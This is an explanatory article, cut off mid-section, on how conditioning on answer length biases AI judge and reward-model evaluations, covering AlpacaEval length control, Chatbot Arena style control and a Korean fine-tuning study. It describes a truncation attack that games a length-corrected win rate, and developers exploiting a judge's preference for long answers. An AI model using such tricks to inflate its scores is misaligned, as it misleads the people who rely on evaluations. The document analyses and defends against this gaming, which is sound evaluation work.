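# Bias from conditioning AI evaluators and reward models on intermediate features

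## What goes wrong when an intermediate feature is held fixed

Post-treatment bias is an error in estimating a cause's effect on an outcome. It arises when an analyst compares only cases that share the same value of something the cause has already altered. The error is well known in medical statistics. A drug trial that compares only surviving patients can make a good drug look bad, because the comparison includes some of the weakest patients, whom the drug kept alive. The same error occurs in the evaluation and training of AI models. Suppose a developer changes a chatbot's training, and the new answers get better ratings but are also longer. Raters tend to like long answers, so the developer tries to make the test stricter by comparing ratings at equal length. The resulting estimate of the training change's effect can be too small, zero, or of the wrong sign.

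In this example, the training change is the cause (or treatment, in statistics) and the rating is the outcome. Length is an intermediate feature, or post-treatment variable, which means that it is measured after the cause has acted and that the cause affects it. Conditioning on a feature means comparing only cases with the same value of it, whether by regression, stratification, filtering or subtraction. Regressing length out of a win rate is conditioning on an intermediate feature, and so is scoring a benchmark only on the items both models answer.

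Ratings of this kind usually start from preference data. A person reads a question and two answers and marks the better one, and a company collects many thousands of these choices. The company records which answer the person chose, but seldom why. A rater may have picked the longer answer because it contained more correct information or because it looked thorough.

A reward model is trained on people's choices between answers to give any answer a score. In the most common form, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. Developers then train a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Any feature that predicts people's choices can raise the score, including a spurious feature, which is one that isn't part of what the developers want to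 measure.

An AI judge is a language model that replaces a rater. It receives a question, one or two answers and instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. AI judges are cheap, so developers use them to rank models by win rate, the share of questions on which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

In a causal graph, letters stand for variables and each arrow stands for a direct influence. Here, T is the cause and Y is the outcome. The role of any other variable depends on the direction of its arrows.

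A confounder is a common source of the cause and the outcome:

T ← C → Y

Suppose a company compares two models using its usage logs, and users send their harder questions to the larger model. Difficulty then affects both which model answers and how good the answer is, so the comparison is unfair until the analyst adjusts for difficulty. If a coin flip picks the model, nothing about the question or the user affects which model answers, so there is no confounder.

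A mediator lies on a route from the cause to the outcome:

T → M → Y

Length is a mediator if the training change (T) lengthens answers and longer answers get better ratings (Y) because they are longer. T may also affect Y in other ways, which a direct arrow from T to Y represents.

A collider has two or more causes of its own:

T → K ← U

If T and U both affect K, then K is a collider, and fixing it can make T and U associated even if they are otherwise unrelated. For example, suppose K is whether a model answers a question, T is the model's caution, and U is how easy the question is. Caution and easiness are unrelated across all questions, but they are positively correlated among answered questions because a cautious model mostly answers easy ones. A variable can be both a mediator and a collider, as answer length often is.

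Two effects need keeping apart. The total effect of T is the whole change in Y when T changes, by every route. The controlled direct effect is the change in Y when T changes while M is set to a fixed value m. Ding (2023), in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference*, writes it as

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)],

where Y(t, m) is the outcome that would follow from setting T to t and M to m. Either effect can be the estimand, the exact quantity an analysis is after, and a good deal of trouble comes from leaving open which one it is.

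Setting a variable means giving it a value regardless of its usual causes, while observing it means taking the value it happens to have. *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables* (Pearl, 2015) shows why this difference matters, using a small graph in which education affects skill and only skill directly affects salary. Suppose we gave everyone x years of schooling and looked at the pay of those who then reached skill level z. Changing x would change who is in that group but not what they earn, because skill determines pay. Suppose instead we took the people who have skill level z today and asked what they would earn with x years of schooling. Education would now matter, because some of them never went to school, and schooling would have raised their skill above z and their pay with it.

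Pearl remarks that he has never seen the former question posed as a research target. Yet an evaluator answers it when comparing ratings at equal observed length after a randomised training change, because the evaluator applies the change, waits for the answers and keeps those that came out at m words. In Pearl's graph, the result happens to agree with the controlled direct effect, since both are zero, but adding one arrow to the graph makes them differ.

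### A worked example

For each incoming question a developer flips a coin. T = 1 sends the question to the model with the training change and T = 0 to the old model. Questions differ in richness, U, meaning how much there is to say about them, and nobody measures it. Length and rating follow two rules:

M = 2T + U + e

Y = T + M + 2U

The noise e and the richness U are standard normal and independent of each other and of the coin. The training change adds 2 units of length, and rich questions draw longer answers. Raters reward the change itself, length, and answers to rich questions. The graph has the arrows T → M, M → Y, T → Y, U → M and U → Y.

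Substituting the rule for M into the rule for Y gives Y = 3T + 3U + e. Because a coin flip assigns T, U and e have the same average in both arms, so the total effect is 3. Setting M to any number m gives Y = T + m + 2U. Switching T from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to Y, so the controlled direct effect is 1.

Now the developer regresses Y on T and M, hoping for that 1. The regression has no access to U, but T and M carry information about it. Knowing both, one knows M − 2T, which equals U + e. That sum has variance 2, and U accounts for half, so the best guess of U is half the sum:

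E[U | T, M] = (M − 2T)/2

Put this guess where U stood in the rule for Y:

E[Y | T, M] = T + M + 2 × (M − 2T)/2 = 2M − T

The coefficient on T is −1, so the change appears to lower ratings by 1, even though it raises them by 3 overall and by 1 if the developer sets the length to any given value. Adding U to the regression recovers the rule for Y exactly, including the coefficient of 1 on T.

| Regression | Coefficient on T | Coefficient on M | Coefficient on U |
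|---|---|---|---|
| Y on T | 3 | | |
| Y on T and M | −1 | 2 | |
| Y on T, M and U | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Comparing two answers of length 2, one from each model, helps explain the reversal. The new model writes 2 extra units on any question, so its answer suggests a question of average richness, with a best guess of U = 0 and an expected rating of 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The old model doesn't add those units, so its answer probably came from a rich question, with a best guess of U = 1 and an expected rating of 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. Matching on length therefore compares the new model's answers to ordinary questions with the old model's answers to rich ones.

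*Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) illustrates the same intuition with two calculus students. Alexa's class had weekly quizzes, which make students study more, and Siri's did not. Knowing only this, we would expect Alexa to do better on the exam. But if we learn that both studied for 28 hours, we should expect Siri to do better, because she studied that much without quizzes and so probably likes mathematics more. Among students with equal study time, quizzes therefore predict a worse exam result, even though they help.

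Neither the coin flip nor a larger sample removes this bias. Randomisation makes T independent of U across all questions, but not among answers of equal length. More ratings would only make the estimate of −1 more precise. As a prediction, −1 is correct, since someone who knows an answer's length and learns that it came from the new model should lower the forecast of its rating by 1. The textbook chapter *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable* starts from this distinction between using a regression to predict an outcome from given inputs and using it to estimate what an intervention would do.

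The coefficient on T is the direct effect minus α × γ × λ, where α is the length added by the training change, γ is the amount a unit of U adds directly to the rating, and λ is the share of the remaining variation in length that comes from U. Here that is 1 − 2 × 2 × ½ = −1. The error disappears if α, γ or λ is zero. With much noisier lengths (variance 9 for e instead of 1), λ falls to 0.1 and the coefficient is 0.6, a modest understatement. With no noise, it is −3. If rich questions drew longer answers but worse ratings, γ would be negative and the regression would overstate the direct effect of the training change. Simonsohn also mentions this upward bias and thinks it is unusual in behavioural experiments.

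### Two faults in one regression

The fall from 3 to −1 is the work of two separate faults, and each accounts for 2 of the 4 points.

Over-adjustment removes a path that is part of the effect being measured. The training change lengthens answers, and longer answers get better ratings, so a developer measuring the total effect would want to include that gain. Deleting the arrow from U to Y, so that Y = T + M, isolates this error. The total effect is still 3, but a regression of Y on T and M gives T a coefficient of 1, which is only the direct effect.

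Holding length fixed can also cause collider bias. T and U both affect length, so fixing it makes them correlated, and U then carries a spurious association from T to the rating. If we restore the arrow from U and instead delete the one from M to Y, then Y = T + 2U, and raters are indifferent to length. The total and direct effects of T are both 1, since none of its effect on the rating passes through length, but the regression still gives −1. Controlling for length can therefore reverse the sign of the estimated effect even when length does not affect the rating.

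Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, include a separate graph for each of these in their catalogue of seventeen. They also describe a variant of over-adjustment that evaluators could easily miss, in which controlling for a consequence of the mediator partly controls for the mediator itself. For example, an analyst who leaves length out of the regression but includes the number of paragraphs has still partly adjusted for length.

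Measuring U and including it in the regression removes the collider bias but not the over-adjustment. The estimate is then 1, which is the correct controlled direct effect but still 2 less than the total effect.

The two faults together also distort any claim about how much of a gain is "due to length". The usual method, mediation analysis, takes the coefficient on T from a regression without length and subtracts the coefficient from a regression with length. In the example, that gives 3 − (−1) = 4, so length seems to explain more than the entire improvement. T actually adds only 2 points through length (two extra units, each worth one point). The subtraction always equals the effect of T on M times the regression's coefficient on M (Ding's textbook leaves the proof as an exercise). Here that is 2 × 2, which is too large because the coefficient on M is 2 when the true value is 1.

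### The rule against adjusting, and Pearl's objection

Statisticians have a rule of thumb against conditioning on any post-treatment variable when estimating the average effect of a treatment on an outcome. Ding traces the rule to papers by Cochran in 1957 and Rosenbaum in 1984, and explains it without a graph, using an argument from Frangakis and Rubin. Comparing the two arms at length m means comparing questions that would get an answer of length m under the new training with questions that would get one under the old. Unless the training change does not affect length, those are different sets of questions, so the difference between their outcomes is not a causal effect.

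The rule against conditioning on post-treatment variables applies to filtering data as well as to regression. In *How conditioning on posttreatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn against controlling for post-treatment variables in a model, dropping observations based on post-treatment criteria, and analysing subsets defined by those criteria. They found these practices often enough in experiments from the leading political science journals to call the problem largely unrecognised in their field.

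*The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable…* (Rosenbaum, 1984) is cited for the rule against adjusting for post-treatment variables, but it is less absolute than that rule. Rosenbaum writes that no single approach suits every observational study, meaning a study in which treatment was not randomly assigned. Adjusting for a post-treatment variable may be advisable when it is a plausible stand-in for an important unmeasured earlier variable, as test scores from the second year of high school might be for scores from before high school. It may also be advisable when the groups differ greatly on a post-treatment variable that the treatment should hardly have affected. In both cases, Rosenbaum wants the analyst to check how much the conclusion changes under different assumptions about how the treatment affected that variable.

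That check matters when the stand-in is a text. Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, used the language model GPT-2 to generate documents in which some paragraphs reflected an unmeasured confounder and others reflected the treatment. The true effect in their simulation was 5. Ignoring the confounder gave an estimate of −2.3. Adjusting for the full text to capture the confounder gave −7.0, which was even further from the true effect. After they removed the paragraphs that the treatment had affected, the estimate was 3.5, with an interval from 1.2 to 5.8. Collider bias may not fully explain the −7.0, since the full text also predicted the treatment almost perfectly and left few comparable documents in the two groups. This single simulation shows that adjusting for text can make an estimate worse, but not how often that happens.

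Pearl argues that whether to adjust for a variable depends on the causal graph, not on whether the variable comes before or after the treatment. The Cinelli catalogue includes both harmful and harmless adjustments. Adjusting for a variable that comes after the cause can be harmless if nothing except the cause connects it to the outcome. For example, adjusting for a version tag in the log files that no rater ever sees would reduce precision somewhat but add no bias. In certain samples that are already selected, adjusting for a post-treatment variable can even help.

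Adjusting for a variable that precedes the treatment can also create bias, through a pattern known as M-bias. One unmeasured factor affects the covariate and the treatment, and another affects the covariate and the outcome, which makes the covariate a collider. In Ding's simulation of a million cases with a true effect of zero, the unadjusted estimate is 0 and the adjusted estimate is −0.2. Rosenbaum advised in a 2002 book, quoted by Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017), that there is "little or no reason to avoid adjustment" for a variable describing subjects before treatment. Pearl regards that as false. M-bias requires an unmeasured factor that affects the treatment, so it cannot arise when the training change is assigned at random, but it can arise when an analyst compares models using data from logs or public leaderboards.

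Part of the dispute took place on the blog of the statistician Andrew Gelman, a former student of Rubin. Gelman (2009), in *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference*, recommends against controlling for intermediate outcomes, but adds that strictly speaking one can control for anything and then process the results to recover the effect of interest. Pearl replied in the comments that if M has been used as an ordinary predictor in a matching procedure, the only remedy is to redo the estimate without it. The worked example is compatible with both positions. The regression gave 2M − T. The new model's answers are on average 2 units longer, so restoring that difference gives 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, the correct total effect. But comparing average ratings without controlling for length gives 3 directly.

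In the AI evaluation cases, the two camps disagree less in practice than their tone suggests. When the cause is randomised and the total effect is wanted, neither would control for a mediator. Pearl's position matters more when someone wants a direct effect. In his comment on the blog, Pearl says that R. A. Fisher made his well-known mistake over an intermediate variable while seeking a direct effect, where one does want to control for the intermediary.

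### When it is right to fix the mediator

Sometimes a developer needs the direct effect. If the product will cap every answer at the same length, users will never get the gain from extra length, so the useful number in the example is 1, not 3. Conditioning on the mediator is then correct, under assumptions that Ding's textbook sets out.

The cause has to be as good as random given the measured covariates, and the mediator has to be as good as random given those covariates and the cause. Assigning T by coin flip meets the first condition but doesn't help with the second, which requires the analyst to have measured every common cause of the mediator and the outcome (U in the example). The groups being compared must also overlap on the mediator. If every new answer is over 500 words and every old one is under 200, no statistical method can determine how the two would rate at 300.

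You cannot tell from the ratings alone that U is missing. Consider a second world without U, where M = 2T plus noise of variance 2, and Y = −T + 2M plus noise of variance 2. Data on T, M and Y from this world have exactly the same distribution as data from the worked example. The total effect is 3 in both, but the controlled direct effect is 1 in the worked example and truly −1 in the second world. Choosing between them requires knowing how questions, answers and ratings are produced, which is what the graph records.

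The direct effect may also depend on the length at which one fixes M. Suppose ratings followed the rule Y = T + M − ½TM + 2U, so that the training change helps less as answers get longer. The controlled direct effect would then be CDE(m) = 1 − m/2, which is positive for answers shorter than 2 and negative for longer ones, so a single "length-adjusted" figure is meaningless unless one specifies the length. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect also fails to measure the effect through length in such a case, because the difference changes with m. Ding notes that the framework of controlled direct effects does not define an indirect effect.

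The problem is harder when the training change affects a common cause of length and rating. Suppose it makes the model state more facts, which both lengthen an answer and please raters. Ordinary regression then fails whether or not it includes the number of facts. Omitting it causes collider bias, and including it blocks the route from training through facts to ratings, which is part of the direct effect the developer wanted to measure. James Robins developed methods for this situation, which Ding presents for treatments that occur in sequence. One of them, the g-formula, takes the average rating at each combination of training, length and number of facts, then averages over the fact counts that each kind of training produces.

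A developer can avoid much of this bias by treating length as a second cause and assigning it at random too, since no common cause then determines how long an answer is. But an instruction to write 200 words may change an answer's content as well as its length, in which case the experiment measures the effect of the instruction rather than of length alone.

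## Removing length from automated win rates

A developer who can't randomise the length of answers can try to remove its influence afterwards with a regression. One version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots using an AI judge, does this. The cause is which model wrote the answer, the mediator is the answer's length, and the outcome is the judge's preference. The regression is meant to estimate the direct effect, which is how much the judge would prefer one model to another if their answers were equally long.

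AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, which its designers chose to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Every tested model is compared with the same baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and both models answer each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, which receives the two answers in random order and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of the 805 probabilities is the win rate, so a model compared with itself scores 50%.

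AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the answers but did not adjust for length, because the human raters in their data also liked long answers. This became a problem when AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, report that developers could exploit the judge's biases more than human raters would probably have allowed. They set out to estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

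### The regression

The method predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction from three terms:

P(tested model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

Here logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the function that also turns reward-model scores into predicted choices. Each model has a single number, and the model term is the tested model's number minus the baseline's.

The length term is φ × tanh(d/s), where d is the tested answer's length minus the baseline answer's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is a coefficient that the regression estimates. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. It equals 0.76 when the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three.

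The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. This difficulty doesn't depend on which model is being tested, so including the term makes the estimates more precise without conditioning on anything the choice of model affects.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recompute the predicted probability for every instruction, and average the results to get the length-controlled win rate.

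Suppose φ is 1 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, which makes the length term 0.76. If the other two terms are zero, the predicted chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^−0.76), or 68%. Setting the length term to zero changes the prediction to 1/(1 + e^0), or 50%, so the regression attributes the whole 18-point lead to length. If the answer were one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, the prediction would be 32% with the length term and again 50% without it.

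Each model gets its own regression so that adding a new model doesn't change published scores. Only the difficulty of the instructions is estimated jointly across all models.

### What the control changed

To see how easily entrants could manipulate the metric, Dubois and colleagues prompted several models to answer "with as much detail as possible", or as concisely as possible while still giving all the necessary information. They compared the win rates with those under the standard prompt.

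| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

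Before length control, a one-line prompt about verbosity could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate anywhere from 22.9% to 64.3%. With length control, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Mixtral's score hardly changed between prompts, but Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with the verbose prompt than with the concise one. Part of that gain may be deserved, because the prompts changed what the models wrote as well as how much, and a detailed answer can contain facts that a concise one leaves out. A metric that gave the same score under every verbosity prompt would not reflect that difference.

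Controlling for length also changed the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Claude 3 Opus went from 29.0% to 40.4%. A long-winded open model built on Mistral fell eight places, from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with open-model developers having exploited the judge's preference for length.

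Their main evidence that the new ranking is better comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement is 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the evidence is only suggestive.

This test also doesn't match the stated aim, because the Arena ranking of early 2024 came from votes without any length adjustment. If people like longer answers, the ranking included that preference, so it measured each model's total effect on human votes. Closer agreement with the ranking suggests that the AI judge valued length more than people did and that the control corrected some of the excess. It doesn't show that the controlled win rate equals the direct effect.

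### The truncation attack

An entrant can exploit the length correction by truncating its bad answers. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers. The entrant leaves 50 good ones intact, all about as long as the baseline's, and cuts the other 950 to a few characters. The judge prefers 30 of the intact answers to the baseline's and none of the truncated ones, so the raw win rate is 3%.

But every loss among the 950 came with a very short answer, and the only answers of normal length are the 50 good ones, 60% of which won. If the regression has no limit on its length coefficient, it will fit this data with a very large coefficient. Setting the length term to zero then brings the predicted win rate close to 60% for all 1,000 instructions, including the 950 on which the model wrote badly.

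Dubois and colleagues tested this by truncating GPT-4's answers. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which length control without any safeguard raised to 25.9%. To limit this, they regularise the fit by penalising large values of φ, so that the model term accounts for poor results before the length term does. With the penalty, the truncated answers scored 12.2%. This is still more than three times the raw figure, but nobody would gain by truncating, since GPT-4's leaderboard entry scored 38.1% with its answers intact.

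The attacker has made answer quality a common cause of length and preference, since quality decides whether an answer keeps its length and also affects the verdict. In the earlier worked example, the richness of a question was a common cause of both without anyone arranging it. The penalty helps against the attack because the attack needs an extreme φ. It gives little protection against an ordinary common cause that produces a moderate φ, because Dubois and colleagues kept the penalty weak enough to leave honest entrants' scores practically unchanged.

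Two other corrections had circulated among AlpacaEval's users. The length-balanced win rate averages the win rate among answers longer than the baseline's and the win rate among shorter ones. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Metric | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
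|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced rate does so badly under attack because the few long answers that survive are all good and always make up half the score. Cruder normalisation is less affected by the attack than the regression is, but does somewhat worse in the other two columns.

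### Whether equal length is the right comparison

An answer may be longer because it covers more of what the user asked, and if so, some of what a length control removes is something users want. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) raise this objection in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of Compar:IA, a French government website that works like Chatbot Arena. Their data hint that completeness matters. Among votes on shorter answers, a difference of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. This could be because short answers often leave something out and long ones seldom do, but it could also be because users value extra length less as answers get longer.

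Dubois and colleagues can reply that they assume the reader wants to compare the two models as if their answers had the same length. Under that assumption, losing the benefit of completeness is not an error, because the direct effect excludes it by definition. The objection is then about which effect to estimate. A company choosing a model for a product will usually care about the answers as users will see them, including their length, so it needs the total effect on users' preferences. Neither AlpacaEval figure measures this. The raw win rate includes the judge's excessive preference for length, and the controlled one removes that excess along with any preference for length that users themselves have.

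The phrase "as if they had the same length" is also ambiguous. A developer could lengthen a 300-word answer to 600 words by repeating its points or by adding new ones, and a judge would presumably react differently to the two. The regression averages over whatever made answers longer in the data.

Extra length is sometimes a sign of lower quality. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) examines an AI judge's comparisons of reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer. It reports that when both models had reached the right answer, the newly trained model's trace won 82.7% of the time if it was much shorter than the other model's and only 20.0% if it was much longer. The paper concludes that the judge was responding to the quality of the reasoning and not to length. The figures rule out a simple preference for long traces, but a simple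 preference for short ones would fit them just as well.

Even under the assumption of equal length, the regression can estimate the direct effect correctly only if every common cause of length and preference has been measured. Because both models answer the same instruction, a rich question lengthens both answers, and much of its influence cancels. Factors that affect one model more than the other, such as knowing a lot about a particular topic, don't cancel. The instruction term can't capture them because it describes how hard an instruction is for the baseline.

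Let W be how much the tested model knows about a topic compared with its usual lead or deficit over the baseline, and suppose the judge pays no attention to length at all:

Length difference: D = 2 + W + e

Strength of preference: S = 1 + W

W and the noise e are independent and standard normal. The tested model is ahead by 1 on average, and since length has no influence here, its direct effect is also 1. For a given length difference D, the best guess of W is (D − 2)/2, so the average preference is 1 + (D − 2)/2, or D/2. At equal length, the average preference is therefore 0, a tie. When this wordy model writes no more than the baseline, it is mostly on topics where its knowledge is weaker than usual.

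For a terse model with the same lead, whose length difference is D = −2 + W + e, the calculation gives a lead of 2 at equal length, double the true value. Such a common cause therefore makes the estimates too low for wordy models and too high for terse ones. AlpacaEval's ranking moved in the same direction, but the verdicts alone are not enough to determine how much of that movement is bias. If knowing more made a model briefer, the error would go the other way.

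Fitting a separate length coefficient for each model also means that the order of two models can depend on the length at which they are compared. The published ranking compares them at the length of the baseline answers, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Suppose model A has a model term of 0.2 and a length coefficient φ of 0.5, while model B has 0 and 1. At the baseline's length, A leads by 0.2. If both wrote answers one standard deviation longer, A would have 0.2 + 0.38 = 0.58 and B would have 0.76.

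### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena adopted a similar regression for human votes in August 2024. *Does style matter?* (2024), an announcement from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, attributes the change to some rankings that looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked near the top, and Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested.

The Arena computes its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a single strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds four features of the answers to the prediction: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature enters as the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020,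 or 0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33). LMSYS then standardises these values and fits the strengths and style coefficients together.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. With that coefficient, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time when the two models are equally strong. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers contain more lists. Any feature in the regression picks up some of the influence of the features left out.

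With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Unlike AlpacaEval's version, style control uses one length coefficient for all models and has no term for the question. The model strengths already account for stable differences between models, so the style coefficients come mostly from variation around each model's usual style. The method then applies those coefficients to the stable differences too. This is reasonable only if a model that usually writes long answers benefits from length in the same way as any model does when one of its answers happens to be long.

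Length is a mediator, since the model that writes an answer determines its length, but LMSYS calls it a confounder. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reuses AlpacaEval's regression to remove length "as a confounding factor", and Dubois and colleagues use both terms. Calling length a confounder makes the adjustment look compulsory, when it is appropriate only for someone who wants the direct effect.

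LMSYS acknowledges in its announcement that the analysis is observational and leaves out common causes of length and quality. For example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step may produce an answer that is both longer and better. The group said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

### Both leaderboards in 2026

AlpacaEval is now mainly a research metric. A copy of its leaderboard page from April 2026 still lists the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, which makes the baseline a weak opponent for current models. Researchers who compare training methods on smaller models continue to report the length-controlled win rate. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, gives raw and length-controlled win rates on the original 805 instructions. Length control has also spread to newer benchmarks. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*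 (2026) tests ways of limiting answer length during training, using the length control built into Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark with an AI judge.

Chatbot Arena, now a company called Arena, claims more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Its leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The month before, Meta had reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 that gave expressive, emoji-filled answers, which users didn't find in the public release (Digital Watch, *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*). The site has since also offered an extended control that adds the number of emoji and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive (LMArena, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*).

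Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two changes in what its leaderboards control for. In August 2025 the company switched its leaderboard for search-based answers back to the unadjusted fit after noticing that style affects votes differently there. In May 2026 it added two terms to the regression for several leaderboards, including the main text one. One corrects for an advantage of the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of a conversation. These terms look like style controls in the code but have a different causal role. Position and conversation history are fixed before the new answer exists, so adjusting for them does not remove any of the answer's own effect on votes.

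Competing leaderboards have also adopted this approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists length, formatting and loading time among the factors it controls for. Users have a real reason to prefer an answer that loads faster, so controlling for loading time again assumes that the goal is to measure a direct effect.

This choice can decide whether one model appears better than another, as it did in RSI Arena, an autumn 2026 experiment in which ten AI agents each trained the same base model into a chatbot and people voted on the results. NVIDIA's own trained version of that base model served as a reference. It led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161 on raw votes, but the two were level with style control, at 1,095 and 1,094. The longer answer had won 72% of the decisive votes.

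Huang and colleagues re-estimated the style coefficients instead of using the Arena's. In the first round, the coefficient was 0.169 for length, with an interval that included zero, and 0.294 for lists. In the second round, after the agents had retrained their models on the votes, the length coefficient was 0.394. Some of the change is noise, since the first estimates rest on only 795 votes, but there is no reason to expect the length coefficient to be the same across models and voters.

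With style control, the chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 207 points behind NVIDIA's in the first round and 35 behind in the second, after retraining. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508 between the rounds. A 61-token answer is only a few sentences long, so the added text probably included some information people wanted, and that benefit can remain in a style-controlled rating. An incomplete adjustment for length could also have helped narrow the gap.

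Zilinskas and colleagues made the most direct check so far of whether such controls bring a ranking closer to capability. They calculated three rankings from 127,092 Compar:IA votes on 116 models: one from raw votes, one controlled for formatting, and one that also controlled for length, vocabulary and sentence structure. The full adjustment moved 36 models by ten places or more. They then compared each ranking with benchmarks that don't depend on preferences, such as science and programming tests.

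The raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and full control lowered it to 0.635. Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks with enough models in common, and full control lowered it on six. The samples were small, between 10 and 38 models, and every interval for the change due to formatting control included zero. These results don't establish that adjustment makes a ranking worse, but they also don't support the view that it reveals capability hidden by style.

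Some of the adjusted positions do look more believable. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Neither model had a matching entry in the Epoch index, so the comparison with that index couldn't test these shifts. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. They say it would take an experiment that varies an answer's presentation while keeping its content the same to find out whether presentation sways voters or accompanies better answers.

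## Response length and skipped questions in a Korean fine-tuning study

In the preprint *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) set answer length in advance and also adjusted for it afterwards by regression. Han used both methods on the same models, so their results can be compared directly. The preprint also reports a bias score that got worse after a safety stage even though the model gave far fewer biased answers, because the score covers only the questions the model answered. All the main results come from one base model, Qwen3.8-27B.

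Han fine-tuned the model to write shorter, less formal Korean by training it further on 519 prompts, each paired with an answer rewritten in that style. Before this training, the model's median answer had 22 sentences and about 1,480 characters, and 97% of its answers contained bullet points. Afterwards, the median was two sentences and 152 characters, and almost no answers contained bullet points. The training objective contained nothing about safety or legal warnings. Han then measured how often the model gave investment warnings without being asked, and how often it declined to answer questions that had no supportable answer.

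### The missing investment warnings

South Korea's Standard Investment Solicitation Rules, an industry code for selling securities, call for disclosures such as warnings that investors can lose their principal and that deposit insurance does not apply. Han turned parts of the code into five rules and gave each model 48 prompts about securities three times, without asking for warnings. This produced 456 pairs per model, each made up of an answer and a warning it should contain.

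Two pattern-matching programs looked for the warnings. The strict one, which follows the wording of the code, found 27.6% of them in the base model's answers and 6.1% in the style-trained model's. The looser one found 36.4% and 14.0%. By both measures, the drop was about 22 points, with 95% intervals of roughly 17 to 27.

Style training is the cause, the presence of a warning is the outcome, and length is a plausible mediator, since a two-sentence answer has little room for warnings. Han first regressed the presence of a warning on the model and the logarithm of answer length. The coefficient on style training changed sign, as though the training had made warnings more likely. Han rejected this result because length is a post-treatment variable and conditioning on it had over-adjusted the estimate.

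Over-adjustment alone would explain the new sign only if the training encouraged warnings. Collider bias could produce the same sign even if it did not. For example, questions about plainly risky products might draw both longer answers and more warnings. When the style-trained model writes a long answer, it would then probably be answering one of those questions, whereas the base model writes long answers to almost everything. A comparison at equal length would therefore favour the style-trained model. The error went the other way in the earlier worked example because the training there lengthened answers.

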